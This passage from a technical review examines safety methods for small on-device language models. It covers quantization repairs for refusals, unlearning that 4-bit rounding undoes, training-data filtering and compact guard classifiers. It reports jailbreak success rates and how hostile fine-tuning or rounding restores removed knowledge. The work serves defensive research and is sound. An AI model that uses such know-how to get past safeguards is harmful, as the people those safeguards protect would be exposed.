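|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
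| Llama-2-7B | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 57.1% | 57.8% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the method recovered about half of what the best competing method lost. Some of that gain may come from choosing favourable settings. When Wee and colleagues varied α from 0.1 to 1, the score moved between 58.1% and 60.1% with no steady trend. Their main result uses the best-scoring α, which they apparently chose using the same test.

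SafetyBench is also a weak guide to refusal, as shown by Al Hakim and colleagues' tests of the GPTQ build of Llama-3.1-8B. Wee and colleagues did test harmful requests on one model, Qwen2-7B, and their method performed best there too.

The calibration text was 128 Wikipedia passages, with no harmful requests. The contrast between the chat and base models therefore reflects everything that chat training changed, including tone and format, not just refusal.

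### Keeping critical weights at 16 bits

Al Hakim and colleagues call their repair Critical Weight Protection. It leaves the most important weights unrounded and quantizes the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. The safety score of a weight is

safety score = (average squared gradient on harmful requests) − β × (average squared gradient on ordinary instructions)

A weight scores high if it matters more for handling harmful requests than for general use. A similar score for fairness uses pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. The software adds the two scores and keeps the top 60% of weights at 16 bits. Each calculation needs only 128 examples.

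The table shows the share of safe replies to harmful prompts in three languages.

| Model and language | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 87.1% | 87.7% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Korean | 81.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% |
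| Qwen2.5-7B, Arabic | 81.4% | 77.6% | 89.1% |
| Gemma-7B, English | 92.9% | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| Gemma-7B, Korean | 50.9% | 45.3% | 54.5% |
| Gemma-7B, Arabic | 57.1% | 56.0% | 62.4% |

The usual explanation, that leaving weights unrounded should bring a build closer to its original, cannot account for Llama's Korean and Arabic results. The original gave safe replies to only 15% of the Korean prompts, while the build did so for 66%, which means that rounding the other 40% of weights made the model much more cautious. Kaya showed that rounding errors can increase refusal, but by about 10 points, far less than the rise of about 50 points in Korean. Without a test of harmless Korean prompts, nobody can tell whether the build recognises harm better or simply refuses more.

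The gains were small on other tests. Protection lowered the attack success rate for Llama from 9.0% to 7.3% on a set of 300 harmful prompts, a difference of five prompts.

Memory use is a bigger problem for phones. With 60% of weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4, the average is 11.2 bits per weight. A 3-billion-parameter model would take 4.2 GB, compared with 1.7 GB for an ordinary 4-bit build and 3.2 GB for an 8-bit one. The file also has to record which precision each weight uses, which takes up to one more bit per weight. An 8-bit build is smaller and simpler, and such builds have usually behaved much like the original models.

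Protecting 20% of the weights is more practical, since the same model then averages 6.4 bits per weight and takes up 2.4 GB. Attacks on Llama succeeded on 6.7% of the 300 prompts, no worse than with 60% protected, although its accuracy on SafetyBench was 2.7 points lower than the original model's. Al Hakim and colleagues also tried using Q-resafe's SNIP score to choose which weights to protect. At every level of protection, SNIP did better on one set of harmful requests and their own score did better on the other. Their score had a clearer advantage on the fairness tests.

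### Repairing a fine-tuned model while compressing it

Fine-tuning a chat model for a new task often weakens its refusals. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) repairs this damage during quantization, which the model has to go through anyway.

They start from the model as it was before fine-tuning. In each layer, they record the activations for 500 harmless and 500 harmful prompts and fit a probe, a simple linear formula that tells the two groups apart:

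probe score = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, averaged over the prompt's tokens, and w and b are learned numbers. A positive score marks the prompt as harmful. The probes were more than 90% accurate in every layer. Fine-tuning moves the two groups closer together, and Tan and colleagues think this is why the model stops refusing.

Quantization then has a different goal for each kind of prompt:

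- For a harmless prompt, the loss is the squared difference between the layer's output before and after rounding, so ordinary behaviour stays the same.
- For a harmful prompt, it is λ × log(1 + e^−(probe score)), where λ sets its importance. This part falls from 2.13 to 0.13 as the probe score rises from −2 to 2, so the software tries to move harmful prompts back to the harmful side.

The software adjusts only how each layer scales and clips its numbers before rounding, without retraining the weights. It uses 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts to do this, in effect searching for rounding errors that increase refusal.

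Tan and colleagues fine-tuned three models on a general instruction set in which 10% of the examples were harmful. They then quantized weights and activations to 8 bits.

| Model | Harmful replies after fine-tuning | After Q-realign | Accuracy after fine-tuning | After Q-realign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44.2% | 8.7% | 48.3% | 47.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.1% | 4.0% | 68.8% | 66.5% |
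| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4% | 5.8% | 74.3% | 72.8% |

With 4-bit weights and unrounded activations, a setup closer to what phones use, harmful replies from Llama fell to 13.6% and accuracy fell to 45.4%. When the activations also had 4 bits, harmful replies fell to 2.9%, but accuracy fell to 28.4% and the text became less coherent. Tan and colleagues rightly do not count this result as a success.

### Who can run a repair

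| Method | What it needs besides the model to compress | Reported cost for a 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Q-resafe | Replies from the original or another aligned model | 1.2 hours on data-centre hardware |
| Alignment-aware quantization | The base model | 26 minutes on one data-centre processor |
| Critical Weight Protection | Harmful requests and a gradient for every weight | no figure |
| Q-realign | The model before fine-tuning, and harmful prompts | 40 minutes on a gaming graphics card |

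The developer can run all four methods. A third party can too if the developer has published the necessary models, as Meta has for Llama. If a company publishes only the chat model, outsiders cannot use alignment-aware quantization, which needs the base model. Q-realign is the easiest for a hobbyist because it works on one layer at a time and needs only 7 GB of graphics memory. But people who convert models with a single command would have to add a step they may not know about, and people who use the converted models would have no easy way to tell whether the step was done.

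None of the teams ran a repair on a phone. Even the 7 GB of memory that Q-realign needs for a 7-billion-parameter model is more than an iPhone app can use, and the phone would first have to download the uncompressed weights. Phones would normally receive a model that has already been repaired. Q-resafe, alignment-aware quantization and Q-realign add little or nothing to the time each reply takes, while Critical Weight Protection makes the model larger and therefore slower to read from memory.

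### Tests that resemble the training data

A repair could teach a model to refuse one familiar style of request without making it much safer. This risk is greatest for Q-resafe with harmful calibration data, because its ten harmful examples and the test requests all come from AdvBench, a set of 520 short, blunt instructions. Memorising the ten examples would hardly change the score, since they make up less than 2% of the set, but the model could learn the style they share with the rest. The repair with harmless chats is better evidence of improved safety, because it used no AdvBench requests and still brought attack success down to 1.8%. It was also tested on AdvBench, though, so the result is weak evidence of how the model handles disguised requests or long conversations.

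The other methods use more separate data for development and testing. Tan and colleagues took harmful prompts from one collection and tested on another. Al Hakim and colleagues used AdvBench to choose weights and tested on four other datasets, but they did not try jailbreaks that adapt to the model.

More seriously, none of the four teams reports how often a repaired model refuses harmless requests that look suspicious. The general quality tests contain few such requests. Si and colleagues found that pruning for safety can double these refusals while nearly eliminating harmful replies. Xu and colleagues checked for such refusals in their cache tests with a separate set of 450 prompts. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which repairs fine-tuned models with a small removable adapter, also measures excessive refusal alongside safety and ability.

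### One repair for each build

Q-resafe derives a correction from one build's replies and adds it to that build's weights. Kaya's experiments suggest that changes in refusal depend on the particular pattern of rounding errors, so a correction made for an AWQ build could be useless or harmful in a GPTQ build of the same model. Critical Weight Protection may carry over more easily between formats because it scores the weights before rounding, but the remaining errors still depend on the format.

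The procedures work on more than one format if someone reruns them for each format. Q-resafe reduced attack success from 19.2% to 5.2% in an 8-bit format, from 23.9% to 5.5% in one 4-bit format, and from 35.2% to 6.0% in another. The reduced rates are about three times the 1.8% in its main result. Al Hakim and colleagues reapplied their method to a GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-7B, where attack success fell from 15.0% to 13.7%, a difference of four prompts out of 300.

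A developer could feasibly repeat a repair for each build. Repairing seven builds of a 7-billion-parameter model, at 1.2 hours each, would take about eight and a half hours of processor time, plus a new safety test for every build. It is less certain that the repairs would work on the builds people put on phones. None of the four teams tested a GGUF build, and their smallest models had 7 billion parameters, nearly twice what a flagship phone can hold.

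## Removing dangerous knowledge before or after training

*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model's weights, so an owner who strips out the refusals can reach it. A model that never had the knowledge, or has truly lost it, is safer whoever owns it. Developers can filter the training data so that the model never learns the knowledge, or they can try unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model.

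Unlearning costs far less because nobody has to train a new model. A developer can also use it after a test reveals a problem or a person asks the company to remove their data. But rounding the weights to 4 bits to fit the model on a phone can bring the knowledge back.

### How much returned at 4 bits

An unlearning method works with a forget set, which is the text the model should lose, and a retain set, which is text it should still handle well. The training minimises

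loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

where α sets how much the retain set counts. The simplest forget loss is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse and makes the forget text less likely. Another is negative preference optimisation, which treats the forget text as a rejected reply, much as Q-resafe treats a quantized model's replies. The retain loss either trains the model normally on the retain set or penalises changes in its predictions there.

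*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six methods, using each of the two forget losses alone and with each of the two retain losses. The researchers started from two 7-billion-parameter models, one fine-tuned on BBC news articles and the other on the Harry Potter novels. These texts are harmless, but it is easy to measure how well a model remembers them. The researchers gave a model the start of a passage and scored how closely its continuation matched the real text, with 100 for a perfect match. The table shows the scores for the novels.

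| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | no figure | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, normal training on retain set | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, penalty for changed predictions | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Negative preference, normal training on retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Negative preference, penalty for changed predictions | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

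At full precision, all four unlearned models reproduced less of the novels than a model that had never trained on them. Rounding to 8 bits changed little. At 4 bits, three of the four again reproduced most of what the model could before unlearning.

Averaged over the novels and the news articles, these four unlearning methods left 21% of the knowledge in place at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. The 83% seems to be relative to the 4-bit version of the original model, which had already lost some of that knowledge. Relative to the full-precision original, the share would be roughly 60%, still about three times the 21% measured at full precision.

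The model trained with gradient ascent and no retain loss still scored zero at 4 bits, but only because the training had wrecked the model, which also scored zero on questions about the retain set.

The choice of 4-bit format made almost no difference here, though it greatly affected refusals in Kadadekar's audit. On the news articles, one unlearned model scored 14.1 at full precision. At 4 bits, it scored 33.8 with plain rounding, 33.7 with AWQ and 33.2 with GPTQ. The model before unlearning scored 34.2 at 4 bits.

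Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with knowledge about famous people. One method taught a model to say it didn't know the answer, which cut its score on questions about them from 76.4 to 25.7. Rounding the model's weights to 4 bits brought the score back up to 47.3.

### Why the change disappears

In the worked example from the first section, the rounding step is 0.08, so a weight of 0.10 is stored as 0.08. If unlearning moves this weight to 0.11, it is 1.375 steps above zero, which still rounds to 1. The file stores 0.08 as before, and the change is lost.

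Developers tend to keep unlearning changes this small on purpose, because larger ones would damage the model's other knowledge. They use a low learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. Zhang and colleagues used 0.00001, a thirtieth of the peak rate in the main training of Llama-3-8B. The retain loss further limits how far the weights move.

A change smaller than the rounding step can still survive if it carries the weight past the nearest boundary, although Zhang and colleagues write that it has to exceed the step. For example, the boundary between 0.08 and 0.16 is at 0.12, so a weight that moves from 0.115 to 0.125 goes from a stored value of 0.08 to one of 0.16. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of 0.01 takes one weight in eight across. That weight's stored value moves eight times as far as intended, while the other seven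 stay the same.

At 8 bits, the possible stored values for the same group of weights are about 0.005 apart. Moving a weight from 0.10 to 0.11 then changes its stored code by two, which is why 8-bit builds keep most of the unlearning.

Rounding also partly undoes the side effects of unlearning. Gradient ascent with a penalty for changed predictions had lowered the model's score on questions about the retain set from 66.9 to 33.7, but at 4 bits the score rose to 51.3. A developer who checked only the quality of the compressed model could conclude that it had improved.

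### Unlearning methods built to survive rounding

The obvious remedy is to make larger changes to fewer parts of the model. Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, raises the learning rate tenfold and updates only the parts with the largest gradients on the forget set, at most a tenth of the model's parts in the main results. On the novels, it cut the 4-bit scores for reproduced text from 66.0 to 0.0 in one case and from 75.6 to 16.4 in another.

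SURE also weakened knowledge and abilities the models were meant to keep. At 4 bits, scores on the retain set were 6 to 16 points lower with SURE than without it, and one model's truthfulness score fell from 35.1 to 0.2 even at full precision. SURE removed the wording of the novels more effectively than their content. One 4-bit SURE build scored 36.9 on questions about the books, compared with 36.8 for the 4-bit build without unlearning.

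Several teams have since tried to make the change large enough without so much damage:

- Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, freeze the model and put all the unlearning into an adapter, so that the combined change is large enough to survive 4-bit rounding.
- *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) restricts unlearning to selected layers and counts the share of changed weights that end up with a different stored value. In Llama-3.2-1B, more of the changes survived in those layers than when the method spread them over the whole model.
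- *QUAIL* (2026) adds a penalty whenever the unlearned model's raw output scores differ from the old ones by less than a set margin.
- *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) adds noise to the most sensitive weights during unlearning, so that the result depends less on their exact values. It reports that forgetting holds up better after rounding and that the model stays useful.

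QUAIL's penalty, averaged over the K output scores, is

penalty = (1/K) × Σ max(0, Δ/2 − |new score − old score|)

If the margin Δ is 1, an output score that has moved by 0.2 adds 0.3 before averaging, and one that has moved by 0.6 adds nothing. This is an indirect guarantee at best, because many tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in the output, and rounding can still erase each of them.

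Concentrating the change doesn't always work either. *TULIP* (2026) edits a model along a single direction in its activations. The edit kept its effect better than competing methods at 8-bit precision but weakened at 4-bit, probably because it was too narrow to survive coarse rounding.

The size of the problem also depends on the method and the test. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), a measure of the knowledge left after negative preference optimisation was 2.1 at both full precision and 8 bits but 30.3 at 4 bits, though other settings gave different patterns. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) tested 150 unlearned models at 4 bits. Rounding brought knowledge back in some and destroyed more of it in others. A developer therefore has to repeat the unlearning test on the build that ships, as with refusals.

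Even if the removal survived compression, an owner could undo it by retraining the model. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* required the removal to withstand hostile fine-tuning, withstand erasing the refusal direction, and leave useful neighbouring skills intact. No method met all three requirements in tests on factual recall and code execution, which served as harmless stand-ins for dangerous capabilities.

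A more promising option for small models uses distillation, or training one model to imitate another's outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) applied unlearning to a model, then trained a new one from random weights to imitate it. The new model learned the wanted abilities but not the unwanted one. Many developers already use distillation, so adding an unlearning step would fit into their work. Distillation should also help with rounding, because the new model has no earlier weights for rounding to restore. However, the experiments used models of at most 500 million parameters and at most 500 steps of hostile fine-tuning.

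### Filtering what the model reads

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data avoids the problem of removing knowledge a model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology that could help someone build a biological weapon. They measured the result with questions on related but fairly harmless facts, such as which mutations appeared when a bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals.

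The filter had two stages. A language model read thousands of scientific papers on these subjects and extracted 6,178 technical terms for a blocklist. Software then searched every training document for the terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training set. The rest could go to a small classifier, which estimated whether each one contained the unwanted material.

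The blocklist alone caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test, but more than half of those it flagged were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues tried filtering with the blocklist alone and with the blocklist followed by a classifier. The blocklist-only version was stricter and removed every flagged document, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main training run and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. The two-stage version added 0.83% to the computation used for training and took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre processors.

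Each model was trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens and had 6.9 billion parameters, about twice what a flagship phone can hold. The table compares the unfiltered model with the one that had the strictest filter. Guessing would score 25% in the first two rows.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biothreat questions, options shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Biothreat questions, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
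| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

Filtering reduced the model to guessing when it couldn't compare the answer options. The filtered model still did better than chance when it saw the options together, perhaps because their wording gives some answers away. The unfiltered model had limited expertise, since the researchers stopped training it once it answered half of the standard version of the test correctly. The result is good evidence that filtering works at this level of knowledge, but weaker evidence that it would work for a model that knows much more.

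Filtering has its clearest advantage when someone tries to put the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the kind of papers the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Earlier post-training safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps.

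Even so, the whole attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and an attacker who can run a few hundred steps can usually run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get than computing time. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 creating the datasets and tests that O'Brien's team used.

Ordinary fine-tuning matters more to most app developers. When the researchers trained their models further on Wikipedia text, the filtered models gained no biothreat knowledge. Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its processing of a dangerous topic, quickly stopped working under the same training.

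### What filtering costs a phone, and whether it survives rounding

Filtering the training data puts no extra load on the phone, because its effect is already in the model's weights. The developer does all the filtering once, before training, so only those who train the model can use this method. A company that builds an app on Llama has to accept whatever Meta chose to filter, and a developer who discovers a gap in the filter has to train a new model to close it.

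Compression also shouldn't restore dangerous knowledge to a model trained on filtered data. Unlearning fails at 4 bits because the weights are still close to those of the original model, which had the knowledge, and rounding can erase the difference. A model trained on filtered data has no earlier version with that knowledge. Rounding errors contain no information about virology, so they could make the model worse at biology but could hardly add facts that were missing from its training data.

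No one seems to have published a test of this argument that compares a filtered language model before and after quantization. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, so someone could easily run one by asking a model the same questions before and after compressing it to 4 bits. The most useful models to test would be those that combine filtering with circuit breaking. Circuit breaking changes a finished model, as unlearning does, so rounding might weaken that part of the protection.

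Filtering training data may be less effective for small models, such as those that run on phones. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford on language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models. However, a phone model would also have less dangerous knowledge without filtering.

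### Where filtering falls short

Filtering works best on facts that appear in a small share of documents. Skills that overlap with useful ones are harder to remove, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives hacking and cyber defence as an example. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, faced this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data because it planned to publish the model's weights.

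Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports Moonshot's results on a test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore doubled the number of tasks the model failed, but the released version kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3.

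The timing of Moonshot's filtering may be part of the reason. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the model as built on the same base as K3, with most of the differences in later training. If so, the filtering came after the model had learned a good deal about software flaws. It probably learned much of the rest from ordinary practice in writing and debugging code.

Kimi is far too large for a phone. It has nearly 3 trillion parameters and would take up about 1.6 terabytes even at 4.5 bits per weight, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a model a thousand times smaller. But the result does show that a developer can remove the obvious material and still release a model that is good at hacking.

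Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using knowledge supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models answered them well when given a summary of the relevant paper before each one. A phone assistant that searches the web or reads the user's documents works in much the same way. Someone who can find the paper can also read it without help, which limits the harm, but the model can still explain it to a person who would not have understood it. Circuit breaking blocked many of these answers, but no defence the researchers tested withstood the summaries combined with fine-tuning.

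A model needs no special knowledge to cause many harms, such as insulting someone, encouraging self-harm or helping to write a threatening message. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of the training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones, possibly because a model has to recognise abuse to decline to produce it.

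## Filters small enough for a phone

Filtering the training data does little to prevent harms that need no special knowledge. Protection against these harms depends mostly on the model's refusals, which vary greatly among models small enough for a phone. A separate filter adds a check that works independently of the chat model, although the two have to share the phone's memory.

### How often small models comply

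*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 chat models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. Each model received 70 harmful questions, both directly and through 11 jailbreak methods. When asked directly, 22 models (37.3%) gave harmful answers more than half the time. Under jailbreaks, 36 models (61.0%) had an average attack success rate above 40%. These figures come from the current version of the study, which first appeared in 2025.

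Training affected robustness more than size did. Google's Gemma models and Microsoft's Phi-3 models were fairly robust. Models that had only supervised fine-tuning were usually 10% to 40% more robust than versions that also had direct preference optimisation, perhaps because that stage often rewards helpfulness more than caution.

In *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency*, Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. Models from the Llama, Phi, MiniCPM and Qwen series complied with roughly 10% or fewer of direct harmful requests, while TinyLlama and two similar models complied far more often. Two jailbreak methods, tried on four of the models, succeeded 20% to 80% of the time.

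The two studies used different questions and judges, so their rates aren't directly comparable. But both found large gaps between models of about the same size, so a developer can gain a lot of safety just by choosing a chat model that refuses well.

Yi and colleagues then used the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 to block harmful prompts before they reached the chat model. The attack success rate fell to between 0% and 2%. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the same guard model also judged whether each attack had succeeded. If it missed a harmful request as a filter, it could easily miss it again as a judge.

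They also tried SmoothLLM, a defence that sends several slightly altered copies of each prompt to the chat model and combines the replies. With it, attacks succeeded 0% to 20% of the time. SmoothLLM needs no second model, but the phone has to generate several replies instead of one.

Wang and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested five lightweight defences. The defences that acted on the prompt helped with some models and attacks but not others. Further training against known attacks made models more robust to similar attacks, but did little against jailbreaks spread over several messages.

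The best of these results therefore came from a filter too big to fit beside a chat model on most phones, even at 4 bits per weight.

### A guard model cut to 440 MB

Meta released a much smaller version in 2024. *LlamaGuard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was made from Llama-3.2-1B. On a phone, that model has 1.5 billion parameters instead of the 1.2 billion it has elsewhere, because the phone software has to store one large table of weights twice.

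| Step | Size afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting model, 16 bits per weight | 2.8 GB |
| Remove 4 of the 16 layers and narrow the others | 2.1 GB |
| Train with 4-bit weights | 0.9 GB |
| Round the table of token vectors to 4 bits | 0.5 GB |
| Cut the output layer to 20 tokens | 0.44 GB |

To choose which layers to remove, the researchers compared each layer's input x with its output y, averaged over the training data:

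similarity = (x · y) / (‖x‖ × ‖y‖)

A similarity value near 1 means the layer hardly changes the direction of its input, so the model can probably do without it. (The paper's text mistakenly says that layers with low similarity make the smallest changes.) In the remaining layers, the researchers kept the 6,400 most active of 8,192 neurons.

The next step was quantization-aware training. Weights share a rounding step in groups of 256:

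step = largest weight in the group, ignoring its sign / 7.5

During training, the software rounds the weights with this step, measures the guard's mistakes with the rounded weights, and adjusts the unrounded ones. Rounding would normally block this adjustment, just as it erases the small changes made by unlearning, so the software calculates the adjustment as if no rounding had taken place.

With groups this large, the scales add only a sixteenth of a bit per weight. Large groups also make the rounding coarser, but this does less harm when the model has been trained with that rounding.

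The last cut is to the output layer. A chat model scores about 128,000 possible tokens every time it writes one, but Llama Guard needs only 20: "safe", "unsafe", the numbers of 14 harm categories, and four tokens for punctuation and formatting. Keeping only these reduces the output layer from 262.6 million weights to about 41,000 and saves 131 MB. This should not reduce accuracy, because the guard never needs the other tokens.

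Finally, the small guard learned to match the token probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard. Unlike plain labels, these probabilities show which examples the larger guard classified with low confidence. This distillation raised the F1 score, the accuracy measure used below, by 1.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

Even under a 3 GB limit, a 4-bit chat model with 3 billion parameters leaves about 0.8 GB free, which is enough for the 440 MB guard but not for the 2.8 GB version.

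### Speed, and accuracy in nine languages

The guard generated at least 30 tokens per second on a Motorola Razr phone, using only the main processor, and produced its first token within 2.5 seconds. Nearly all of that delay comes from processing the input text. For someone who sends 50 messages a day, 2.5-second delays would add up to about two minutes of waiting.

Meta measured accuracy with F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged examples that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful examples that the guard flags:

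F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is a poor measure of how often the guard blocks harmless text, so the researchers also report the false-positive rate, the share of harmless examples the guard flags. The table compares the 2.8 GB version of Llama Guard with the 440 MB one.

| Language | F1, 2.8 GB | F1, 440 MB | False positives, 2.8 GB | False positives, 440 MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
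| English | 0.899 | 0.904 | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| French | 0.939 | 0.873 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| German | 0.851 | 0.847 | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| Italian | 0.897 | 0.897 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Spanish | 0.840 | 0.855 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Portuguese | 0.798 | 0.844 | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| Hindi | 0.815 | 0.782 | 8.8% | 10.4% |
| Vietnamese | 0.819 | 0.825 | 9.9% | 13.0% |
| Indonesian | 0.875 | 0.833 | 8.3% | 12.1% |

The small guard's F1 score in English was slightly higher than the larger one's. Fedorov and colleagues write that it also matched or beat the larger guard in five of the eight other languages, but by their own figures it did so in only four (Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese). German would be the fifth if a drop of 0.004 counted as a match.

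The results for false positives are worse. False positives rose in six of the eight other languages and fell in none. They rose sixfold in French and more than doubled in German. A developer who checked only the English results would conclude that compression had not made the filter worse.

All these figures come from Meta's internal test data, which use the harm categories the guard was trained on. This helps explain why the small guard had a higher F1 than OpenAI's GPT-4 in every language, since GPT-4 had no training on these categories and worked from instructions alone. Meta's 8-billion-parameter guard is a more useful comparison. Its false-positive rate was 4.0% in English and 3.2% in German, and Fedorov and colleagues recommend it to developers who have room for it. They also warn that the small guard may lack the up-to-date knowledge to judge claims about elections, defamation or copyright.

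### A classifier with 15 million parameters

Llama Guard is still a language model that writes its verdict as text. A plain classifier, which reads a text and outputs a single probability, can be much smaller. For *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) trained one with 15 million parameters, which would take 60 MB even at 32 bits per weight. It reads each prompt before the chat model does. If it classifies the prompt as one a model shouldn't answer, the app shows a refusal and the chat model never runs.

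GPT-4o wrote the 2,440 training prompts. For each of 61 kinds of harm, the researchers asked it for 20 related prompts that it could answer and 20 that it could not. The classifier averaged about 135 milliseconds per prompt across a OnePlus 12, a Pixel 8 and a Galaxy S21, although some prompts took almost half a second on the Pixel.

Nakka and colleagues compared it with larger guards on two sets of harmful prompts, one of 50 and one of 120. They sent each set directly and through two jailbreak methods. The table gives the share of prompts that each filter caught, with the smaller set first. The two larger guards have 7 billion parameters or more.

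| Filter | Direct requests | First jailbreak method | Second jailbreak method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLMGuard | 88.0%, 96.7% | 100%, 100% | 94.0%, 84.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100%, 95.8% | 96.0%, 86.7% | 68.0%, 76.7% |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 96.0%, 85.0% | 100%, 100% | 98.0%, 100% |

LiteLMGuard caught about 94% of the prompts overall, which is impressive for its size. But every prompt in this comparison was harmful, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The first jailbreak method puts each request into the same kind of template, so LiteLMGuard may have earned its perfect score there by learning little more than to reject the template. Sending harmless requests in the same template would have shown whether it had.

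The only evidence on false alarms comes from the classifier's own test data. Nakka and colleagues report error rates of 1.6% and 2.9% for the two classes but don't say which is the share of harmless prompts wrongly blocked. The percentages fit 4 errors among 248 prompts of one class and 7 among 240 of the other, so either rate is based on only a few errors. GPT-4o wrote the test prompts in the same way as the training data. People write less tidily, so the false alarm rate could be quite different on their messages.

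The filter made the most difference to chat models with weak refusals. Phi-2 answered 86% of the direct requests in the smaller set without the filter and 12% with it. That 12% is the same as the share of prompts the filter missed, so with a model like Phi-2, the user's protection depends on how many prompts the filter catches. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 2% without the filter.

Unlike repairs to a model's weights, a separate classifier works the same way with any chat model or build, so a developer can keep it when the chat model changes.

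### A guard model distilled into 100 vectors

Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues at Qualcomm, which makes phone processors, tried to get the benefit of a guard model without running one. Their method, described in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026), uses a soft prompt. A language model turns each token of a message into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. A soft prompt is a set of extra vectors, corresponding to no actual words, that the software places in front of the user's message. Training finds the numbers that have the desired effect, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

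The method trains these vectors to reproduce the behaviour of a chat model paired with a guard. For each training prompt, the chat model writes a reply and the guard estimates the probability p that it is safe. The pair would show the user the reply if it is safe and a stock refusal if it isn't. Training adjusts the soft prompt to maximise

score = p × min(0, log(q(reply) / p)) + (1 − p) × min(0, log(q(refusal) / (1 − p)))

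where q is the probability that the chat model with the soft prompt gives to that text. Suppose the guard considers a reply 90% likely to be unsafe, so p is 0.1. If the model gives the refusal a probability of 9%, the second part of the score is 0.9 × log(0.1), or −2.07. It rises to zero as the probability of refusing reaches 90%, after which there is nothing more to gain. When the guard considers a reply safe, the first part dominates and training preserves the original reply. Nobody has to label the prompts, because the guard does it.

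The researchers used 100 vectors and a single pass through 10,000 prompts. For Llama-3.2-3B, the vectors take 0.6 MB at 16 bits, and their entries in the key-value cache take 11.5 MB. This agrees with the reported memory increase of less than 1%, and computation increased by under 10%. By contrast, adding a guard to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model doubled the memory and more than doubled the computation per token, from 2.1 to 4.6 billion operations.

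Llama Guard 3, a larger guard model with 8 billion parameters, classified 71% of the small Llama model's replies to harmful prompts as safe without protection and 99% as safe with the smaller guard model running. Soft prompts improved the score by 20% on the same test, but only by a little over 5% on a collection of jailbreaks. The guard used to train the soft prompts belongs to the same family as the one that rated the results, so both may miss the same kinds of harm.

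Alfarra and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the imitation's rate of safe replies can differ from the original pair's. If the total variation distance between their outputs (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is 0.05, the rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points. The limit is useful only when the distance is small, and training can't ensure that for a new jailbreak.

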